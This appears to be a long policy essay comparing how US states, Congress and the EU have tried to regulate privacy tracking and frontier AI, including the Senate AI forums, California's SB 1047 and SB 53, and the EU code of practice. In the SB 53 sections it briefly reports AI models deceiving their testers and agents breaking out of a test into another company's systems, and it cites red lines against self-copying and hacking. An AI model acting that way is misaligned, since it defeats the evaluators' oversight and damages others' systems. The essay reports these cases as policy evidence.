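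Tene and Hughes left open the possibility that such processes could succeed. They recommended achievable goals, clear voting rules, fair representation, an early draft to work from and a chair with the power to record decisions. These would have saved time, but their last recommendation, to back the talks with formal rulemaking, seems by far the most important, because it might have given advertisers a reason to sign, which a better chair could not have done.

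### Global Privacy Control

The later history of browser signals supports that view. In 2020 a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC), which works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding a line to each request for the website to read. But in 2018, under pressure from a stricter ballot initiative, California had passed a privacy law that let residents tell businesses to stop selling their personal data, and the state's regulations required businesses to treat a signal like GPC as a valid request to do so. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal.

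The law also removed the need to agree on what tracking meant. GPC is a request that a business not sell a person's data or share it for targeted advertising, and the statute defines those terms. Many Do Not Track advocates wanted more. A shop can still record what visitors do on its own website, and nobody has to ask permission before collecting data. Brave and DuckDuckGo, which market their browsers as private, send the signal by default, much as the last version of Do Not Track would have allowed.

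By 2026 about a dozen states required businesses to honour such signals, while elsewhere in the country compliance was mostly voluntary. Firefox had replaced its Do Not Track setting with GPC. The largest browsers had been slower to offer the new signal, and in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required them to. He signed a revised version in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, it requires all browser makers to give Californians a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

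## The US Senate's closed AI Insight Forums and the House task force

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, tried to prepare Congress to legislate on AI. He thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for so large a subject, so he invited executives, researchers and critics to nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The House of Representatives set up its own task force the following year. Neither effort led to a law on frontier models, and people still disagree about whether the secrecy of the Senate forums was partly to blame.

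### Nine meetings without cameras

Schumer hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They moderated the discussions, each on a theme such as elections, the workforce or national security. All senators and their staff could attend, but reporters and the public could not. The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later wrote that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met. They did not ask the guests to draft or agree on anything.

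The Senate released written statements but no full record of the discussions. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reconstructs much of what people said from guest lists and interviews. The first forum had 22 guests, about 60 percent of them from well-known technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. More than 65 senators attended, but they could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that closed sessions for "tech giants" set a terrible precedent.

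Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. The question was so broad that someone who wanted a licence for every frontier model and someone who wanted one narrow rule on deepfakes could both say yes. This agreement resembles the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and colleagues suspected in state legislatures. The guests disagreed as soon as they discussed how to regulate, with some asking for a new agency and others preferring to rely on existing bodies.

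Later guest lists were more balanced. Over the first six forums, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. The ninth forum, on national security, was again lopsided: its 21 guests included only two civil liberties groups and one union. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) counted 165 guests across all the forums.

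Senators' attendance fell as the guest lists improved. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth forum. But staff stayed interested. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, saw around 80 of them taking notes.

### The eighth forum

The meeting on 6 December 2023 came closest to a direct exchange between safety advocates and opponents of AI regulation. Its 17 guests discussed "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The safety advocates included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, AI researchers who had called for a six-month pause that March. They also included Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The other side included Martin Casado, a partner at the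 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Anthropic and OpenAI also sent people.

Their written statements differed most clearly on who should have to prove what. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared a potentially dangerous AI system to a new drug, whose maker must show that it is safe. He wanted that proof before a developer fully trained the system, and an off-switch for regulators. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, asked for proof before release, starting with proof that a system would not cross a few "red lines" such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, went further and proposed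 licences for frontier development, a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

*Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) puts the burden of proof on the people predicting disaster and argues that they have offered little or no data. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* argues that government should regulate applications, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. It compares a large model to a powerful electric motor and says that nobody regulates motors by horsepower. The comparison works less well for AI agents that, unlike motors, can act on their own.

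*Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) allotted an hour to risks and an hour to solutions. According to Miller, Schumer then gave each guest up to thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Casado later remembered Young asking the question, and who asked it is hard to confirm without a public transcript.

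Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits but saw little point in being exact, because any number in that range was unacceptably high. Russell rejected the question, saying that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", since people can still choose what to build. Omaar put the risk in the same range as other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator, and several guests put it at zero.

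Ng's written statement included detail that did not fit into thirty seconds, splitting one route to extinction into three steps. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity (a chance of less than 1 in 1,000), other leading systems would have to fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the first system would have to gain the means (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives a chance of less than 1 in 10 million over a century.

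Ng offered the numbers as an illustration and called some of the assumptions debatable. The second step looks especially doubtful. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turns one system against people may well affect the others, making them less likely to stop it. With a 50 percent chance at each of the last two steps, the answer becomes 1 in 4,000. The forum had two of the people best placed to argue about how much one such failure would raise the chance of the next. That question is close to the crux of their disagreement, but a round of quick estimates gave them no chance to discuss it.

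### Arguments about motive

Russell told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with "a financial interest in the matter", and was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. The Senate published no list of the answers, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Even if Russell was right, the pattern does not show that money shaped the guests' beliefs, because people who already think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it.

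Ng made a similar accusation against the other side. In his written statement, he accepted that some people were sincere, but suggested that large companies stoked fear to get rules that would shut out competitors, and that nonprofits invented "phantoms" to raise money to fight them.

The claim about large companies is a version of regulatory capture, in which businesses get regulators to serve them instead of the public. Casado also warned in his statement that large companies would exploit licensing at the expense of startups. Guests told Miller that this theory was quickly dismissed in the room. It deserved more time, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still gain from a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A week later, Ng (2023) was still worried about capture in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*.

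Bengio also feared that AI would concentrate power. Casado's answer was open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Bengio thought releasing the most capable models this way could be catastrophic, and suggested several publicly funded laboratories in different democracies instead. The two camps might have made progress on this issue, or at least discussed which models were safe to release.

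Some guests did not fit either camp. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society told senators that the best way to address future risks was to deal with the harm AI was already doing (*Written Statement*, 2023). Okezue Bell of the youth group Fidutam told Miller that this was among the most contentious topics of the day. A forum that chose guests only by whether they fear extinction would miss this topic.

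Nobody measured the guests' opinions before and after the discussion. Ng called it a "rousing dialogue" and was grateful that smart people in government were paying attention, but he still considered accidental extinction extremely unlikely. Young may have learned something more useful. He said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* that risks varied in degree and that Congress needed a vocabulary and a method for measuring them.

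### The roadmap and the shadow report

The four hosts published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for Senate committees. They called on the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation as soon as possible. On regulation, they mostly encouraged committees to "consider" or "explore" options, much as NTIA's facial recognition document had done with companies.

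They did support more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops measurements and standards, to test and evaluate AI. Ng and Bourgon, who disagreed about extinction, had both asked for this in their statements. Ng hoped that such agencies would work out which fears were realistic, while Bourgon wanted to lay the groundwork for regulating future threats. The two sides were most divided over whether developers should need permission, and the roadmap contained no general licensing scheme.

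Opponents of regulation welcomed parts of the roadmap. In *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, CEI, a free-market think tank, approved of the absence of a broad new agency and of mandatory licences and audits. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected praise from IBM, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and from Omaar. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, liked much of the roadmap but objected to possible new export controls and to an idea for restricting sensitive AI information as the government restricts nuclear secrets.

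Civil society groups were almost uniformly critical. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who attended the second forum, said the hosts had started where landmark legislation usually ends up, "whittled down by compromise". AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic".

Within days, AI Now and other groups released a "shadow report" that collected existing research and proposals on subjects the senators had largely passed over. In Hendrix's *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (2024), Sarah West of AI Now called it the evidence Congress "could have run with from day one". Many of the groups behind it had never been invited. Color of Change, a racial justice organisation that had been invited, asked why Schumer had waited until after the roadmap to urge committee chairs to advance bills.

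The question was fair, because Schumer had announced the forums in June 2023 and the process took eleven months, ending less than six months before a national election. However, committees did not have to wait for it, and three of them held hearings on AI in the same week as the first forum. The forums probably gave hesitant senators a good excuse to delay, rather than stopping anyone from acting.

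Young, one of the hosts, saw the forums partly as a way to slow regulation. In a conversation with Casado that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published online, he said they had helped "keep certain colleagues honest" who might otherwise have moved aggressively to regulate. He also said that senators who had heard from the experts generally accepted the need to regulate, but only with a light touch. If he is right, the forums moved some senators in the direction opponents of regulation wanted.

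### How the negotiations ended

Senate committees took up several AI bills after the roadmap came out. The Rules Committee considered three on elections that same day, and two months later Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, praised progress in the Commerce and Homeland Security committees. None of the main proposals became law before Schumer's party lost its majority in January 2025. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away from the negotiations.

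That accusation is hard to check because the parties bargained in private and Schumer had reason to blame the other side. But a strong law was unlikely to pass, whichever side left the talks. Republicans controlled the House, and Grisales (2023), in *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress*, reported at the time of the first forum that Speaker Kevin McCarthy opposed a new AI agency. Opponents of regulation also had little to lose if the talks failed.

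### An evenly split task force in the House

In February 2024, McCarthy's successor, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed twelve members from each party to a House task force on AI. Its chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, and co-chair, the Democrat Ted Lieu, were both Californians with training in computer science. The 24 members questioned more than 100 experts at hearings and roundtables and then worked on a common report, whereas in the Senate the four hosts had written the conclusions after outsiders talked.

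The House task force published its report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It favoured regulating AI gradually and sector by sector, and wanted lawmakers to ask first whether AI had created a new problem or a new version of an old one. This was closer to what opponents of regulation wanted than to the proof of safety Bengio wanted. Splitting a task force evenly between the parties keeps either from outvoting the other but, like a consensus rule, favours whichever party wants to do less.

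The members from both parties agreed on 89 recommendations but avoided choosing a side on pre-emption, the question that mattered most to the industry. They described it as a tool that Congress could use, listed the complications and recommended a study of existing AI rules. Five months later House Republicans, with Obernolte's support, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill.

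Very little in either document became law. The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them. The Senate hosts had supported considering such a law, but its main sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not among the hosts. The act puts no duties on the developers of frontier models.

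### Whether secrecy helped or hurt

Young argued that the absence of cameras made the forums more candid. Capps agreed, telling Lazzaro that senators asked well-informed questions and nobody was trying to score partisan points for television. He saw disagreement among the panellists but none among the senators. As host and guest, Young and Capps were likely to value the forums, but their point about senators is plausible because politicians can more easily ask basic questions or agree with opponents in private.

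It is less clear that the guests needed privacy. At the eighth forum, at least, their reported remarks closely matched what they had written for publication, and several spoke to reporters afterwards. Bourgon and Casado were already public advocates. Privacy would matter more to company scientists who disagreed with their employers, or to firms willing to reveal what regulation they could accept. Nobody has reported that kind of disclosure from the forums.

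Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public. In November 2026 they argued that the secrecy had contributed to the bills' failure, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. They pointed out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, had held public hearings.

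Their account of what the public lost is convincing. Miller could report that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a lot of speaking time at the fourth forum, but nobody can read what he said or how senators responded. Their claim about the bills is much weaker. Committees did hold public hearings on AI that autumn, and the election bills also went through a public stage. A national privacy bill had passed a House committee overwhelmingly in 2022, without any closed forums, and it failed too.

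The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) makes a related argument that large technology companies win behind closed doors and lose when senators have to vote in public. Its best example is the moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz negotiated a compromise version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but the deal fell through. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed (Privacy Daily, *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025).

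The margin overstates how many senators cared about the issue. At least four Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium before the vote. Together with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they had enough votes to remove it, so the other senators had little reason to defend an unpopular measure that was going to lose. The vote still suggests that publicity makes it politically risky to side openly with the industry. But it only blocked a proposal, whereas passing a safety law would require senators to agree on a text, which is harder to do in public.

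Congress could let opponents talk in private, publish a transcript some months later and hold every vote in public. The public would pay more attention now than in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, although Buchanan's polling suggests that AI mattered far less. The AI committees and caucus that members of Congress proposed in late 2026 will have to decide how much of their work to do in public.

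## California's expert working group and the law that followed a veto

The congressional forums and task force produced advice but no law on frontier models. California passed one in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill. In between, Newsom asked a group of academics to work out what the state should do. Neither the AI companies nor their critics had seats in the group, so it acted as a go-between for them.

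### What Senate Bill 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with expensive modified versions of them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), imposed many of its duties before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

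The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a new state board would approve changes to the definition of a covered model. If a model hurt people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

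Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did many venture capitalists, including Andreessen Horowitz. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the companies argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of how companies develop it, and OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the shutdown rule would discourage people from building on open models, because the original developers might have to switch them off. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats in Congress, also criticised the bill.

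Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after legislators adopted some of the company's amendments. Some safety advocates thought those and other amendments had weakened it. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and it gave the state less power to act before any harm occurred.

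Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate approved the original version by 32 to 1 in May. In August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill was weakened, probably because the companies began lobbying seriously only after the first vote.

### A veto that pointed in two directions

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He had two main objections. The bill singled out models by their cost and size, so a small but dangerous model would escape it and the public might feel safer than it was. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could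 do.

The first objection called for a broader law and the second for a narrower one. Wiener complained about this in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The veto message did not describe a bill that Newsom would sign, so both sides had to wait for his experts' recommendations.

### Who was in the group

Newsom chose three people to lead the working group. Li had been one of the bill's best-known opponents, and her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute that takes no institutional positions on policy. Carnegie had published Kohler's balanced account of the dispute shortly before the veto. Jennifer Chayes was dean of computing at the University of California,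 Berkeley.

Britain had picked Mary Warnock partly because she had no professional stake in IVF. Choosing Li was riskier, since safety advocates could easily have dismissed the group's report as the work of the side that had just won. But opponents of SB 1047 would find it harder to ignore a warning about severe risks signed by Li than one from Bengio.

All 23 people credited with producing the report worked at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie or Harvard. The group consulted outside reviewers with very different views, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe.

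The group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society, and promised not to publish them or say who had written what. Confidentiality may have made people more candid, though some chose to publish their own submissions. There was only one round of comments, so opponents had no formal opportunity to answer each other's arguments. The final report summarised the comments without naming anyone.

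That summary did show some agreement. Many people who commented on which models a law should cover said any threshold must change as the technology does. They disagreed about using computing power as the measure. Some thought it necessary and others wanted the group to reject it more firmly, but all accepted that it had serious flaws. The final report criticised the measure more strongly than the draft had.

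CalMatters reported praise for the draft from Wiener, from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, and from Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, who said there was "something for people on both sides". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired a group that campaigns on technology and democracy, thought its main advice to California was to wait and see. Because the draft endorsed no particular bill, both sides could praise it without conceding anything. Six months later the CCIA opposed the bill that Wiener based on the final report.

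### What the report recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles. The most important for the dispute concerned what counts as evidence. Lofgren and other critics had objected that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical risks. The report answered that good evidence includes modelling, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

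They also found that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and several companies' models had shown signs of deceiving the people testing them. The report's position on whether the risks justified action was therefore closer to that of safety advocates.

The working group's report was closer to the companies' position on how to address AI risks. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers, who know their own models best, publish how they test them and manage the risks, and outsiders can check what they publish. It did not propose that developers prove a model safe or get permission to release it. At the time, major developers scored an average of only 47 percent on an academic index for how much they disclosed about risks, and 31 percent for how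 much they disclosed about reducing them.

Bommasani and colleagues said that disclosure alone was often not enough. They wanted independent evaluators, legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. They described the principles as a package, but legislators did not adopt all of it.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended that lawmakers setting the scope of regulation use computing power, if at all, as a first filter to find models that need closer attention. Computing power can be estimated before training starts, but it predicts risk poorly. The report also advised against thresholds based on company size, since a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done.

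### From the report to Senate Bill 53

Wiener had already introduced a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. After the report came out, he added many of the group's recommendations to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from that September, calls the final version "much narrower than its predecessor".

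| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; penalties up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Not among its principles | No new liability for harm; up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules or the developer's own framework |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
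| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not among its principles | No requirement |
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety protocol | Publish safety and security practices, test results, data sources and effects of use | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Incidents that increase the risk of critical harm | Required from developers, voluntary for users; narrow at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly incidents that have already hurt people |
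| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations or unreasonable risks | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees who work on safety risks, including dangers that break no law; no contractors |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dangerous models from small companies can therefore still be exempt from most of the rules, which was the weakness Newsom had criticised most prominently in SB 1047. He signed SB 53 anyway, on 29 September 2025. Either he had changed his mind about thresholds or, more likely, he had objected more to other parts of SB 1047.

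SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, covering topics such as how they identify catastrophic risks and secure their models. The state does not decide what counts as safe, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic, which supported the bill, was more worried that without it, competition might push companies to cut back their existing safety programmes. The law doesn't forbid such cuts, but it should make them more visible, because companies must publish and justify any major change to their framework within 30 days.

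### Whether the group reduced the conflict

The fight over SB 53 was quieter. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, but none was on the committee's list of SB 53's opponents, and neither was Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic went from measured support to a clear endorsement. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had welcomed the veto, now took the softer position of opposing the bill unless legislators amended it, as did the trade groups CCIA and TechNet. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright.

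A company absent from the list was not necessarily satisfied, because its trade association could object on its behalf. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European commitments instead. After he signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step, while Andreessen Horowitz still objected to the state regulating how companies develop AI.

Opposition probably eased mostly because legislators weakened the bill, not because the experts' arguments persuaded the opponents. If the report had won them over, they should have objected least when the bill followed it most closely. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual independent audits from 2030, in line with the report's call for outside evaluation. The bill then also protected contractors who blew the whistle. The committee approved it by 10 to 0, but the trade groups still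 opposed it. By September, legislators had removed the audits and the protection for contractors, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the staff analysis, they made these changes to address the opponents' concerns.

The bill also required little that large developers weren't already doing. In its letter of support, Anthropic said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed.

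Newsom's involvement probably mattered too. He had chosen the experts, so vetoing a bill based on their report would have been awkward. Opponents therefore had less reason to hope for a second veto and more reason to bargain over details, although he had not promised to sign and supporters were still urging him to after the bill passed. To the extent that his position made opponents more willing to bargain, the group deserves some of the credit, because its report made a second veto more awkward.

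Companies may also have feared a harsher law in New York. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. A company facing both bills had good reason to want California's to become the model for other states. This motive is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish how much it influenced anyone in Sacramento.

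Nobody measured whether the two sides came to trust each other more, but later election spending suggests that they didn't. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz's founders, spent heavily against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's bill.

### How each side used the report

Almost everyone in the final debate cited the report. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. Anthropic said the bill put "trust but verify" into practice. The trade groups quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size and its advice to be careful about publishing specific vulnerabilities.

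The trade groups were right that the revenue test exempts small developers of powerful models from most of the duties, as the report had warned. But the test also answered an earlier complaint that regulation would crush startups, and it is hard to satisfy both complaints. The groups' claim that a $1 million fine would be excessive for a paperwork error is weaker, because that amount is the maximum, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that could face it.

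The report was still useful because it gave both sides a common text to quote. They could argue over whether the bill matched the report, which is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous and easier to answer. The group finished in about nine months, while the average negotiated rule took 835 days. The parties had no representatives in the group, so they couldn't veto a sentence or drag out the meetings.

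But for the same reason, nobody had agreed to anything. In a negotiation, the companies might have accepted audits in exchange for removing the shutdown rule, and would then have had some reason to defend the bargain. In California they gave up nothing, so they were free to welcome the report's moderation and still lobby against the audits. The working group could have made that harder by identifying which recommendations it considered essential to a bill.

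### What safety advocates gave up

The largest loss was the duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports honestly can comply with SB 53 even if its model is dangerous. Stuart Russell, who had told the Senate in 2023 that developers should prove their systems safe before release, still praised SB 53. He said AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, which helps explain why a modest law seemed worth having.

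The loss of audits matters almost as much. "Trust but verify" depends on outsiders being able to check a company's claims, but SB 53 leaves that largely to the company's own employees. Contractors who test models for dangerous behaviour are well placed to notice a false claim, but the law's whistleblower protections don't cover them. An earlier version of the bill would also have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the final law, they send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential.

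Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July version covered any loss of control over a model that damaged property, but the final law covers loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. If another company's agents did something similar, and nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the company in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The report advised starting with a narrow definition so that serious cases would not get lost among trivial ones, but the law's definition leaves out the near misses that regulators could learn most from.

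Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also backed SB 1047. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) described that bill's veto as a setback for responsible AI development around the world. A year later, the two sponsors settled for a much weaker bill. That was probably sensible, because the alternative was no law, and SB 53 gave California a structure that later legislators could strengthen.

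### New York, Washington and the law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but outsiders won't be able to judge how well it works for some time. The emergency services office's first summary of incidents and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and both will omit company names. The state's technology department must also advise legislators each year on whether to change the definition of a covered model, which will show whether the law can adapt as nearly everyone said it should. SB 1047 would have let the state change the threshold by regulation, but under SB 53 the legislature has to pass another bill.

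New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that reduced the fines and brought it much closer to California's law. The two largest state efforts to regulate frontier models therefore have similar disclosure rules, which weakens the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The similarity also suggests that California's compromise reduced what safety advocates could get in other states.

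Opponents of state regulation had meanwhile turned to the federal government. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed in the US Senate before SB 53 passed, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by late 2026 Congress had not generally pre-empted state AI laws.

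Some supporters of the California bills would accept federal pre-emption under certain conditions. Wiener said in 2024 that he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced SB 1047, and Anthropic wrote in its letter that frontier safety was best handled nationally. SB 53 allows the state to recognise federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict. The remaining dispute is whether Congress should have to pass such rules before it overrides state laws.

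## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, placed broad duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. A group of independent experts then worked out what those duties meant in practice, whereas California's experts had advised before legislators wrote a law. Nearly a thousand people from companies, campaign groups, universities and governments could comment on the European experts' drafts. Since the law already existed, these participants argued about how to regulate frontier models rather than whether to.

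### Why the Act left the details to a code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

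The Act states these duties in a few paragraphs and does not specify details such as which tests a company must run. Testing methods change much faster than the EU can amend a law. European product rules usually leave such detail to harmonised standards, but standards bodies take years to write them, and the duties applied from August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), providers could rely on the code to show compliance until a suitable standard existed.

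Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from more trust. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the code, but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

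The Act also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. An AI company that blocked the code would therefore still have had to meet the Act's obligations, with less say over what they meant, whereas Monsanto and the online advertisers could let their talks fail and keep the status quo. Safety advocates also had reason to want a code, because fears about Europe's competitiveness might have led the Commission to write weaker rules.

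### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the process online on 30 September 2024. By then it had received almost 430 submissions to a written consultation, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

A thousand people were too many to negotiate a text together, so the AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it. There were 13 of them, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They ran four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance.

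Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Unlike Mary Warnock, he was already a prominent supporter of strict rules, and companies could easily have taken his appointment as a sign that safety advocates had already won. But the chairs needed companies to sign the code, which limited how strict Bengio or anyone else could make it.

After the first draft, the working groups met online, one group a day. The chairs explained their progress and a "balanced set" of participants spoke, while everyone else could give their views through interactive questions, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Participants also rated each measure in the draft on a written form, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). Their answers were more useful to the drafters than the answers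 to GM Nation?'s questionnaires had been to British ministers, because they addressed specific provisions that the drafters could rewrite.

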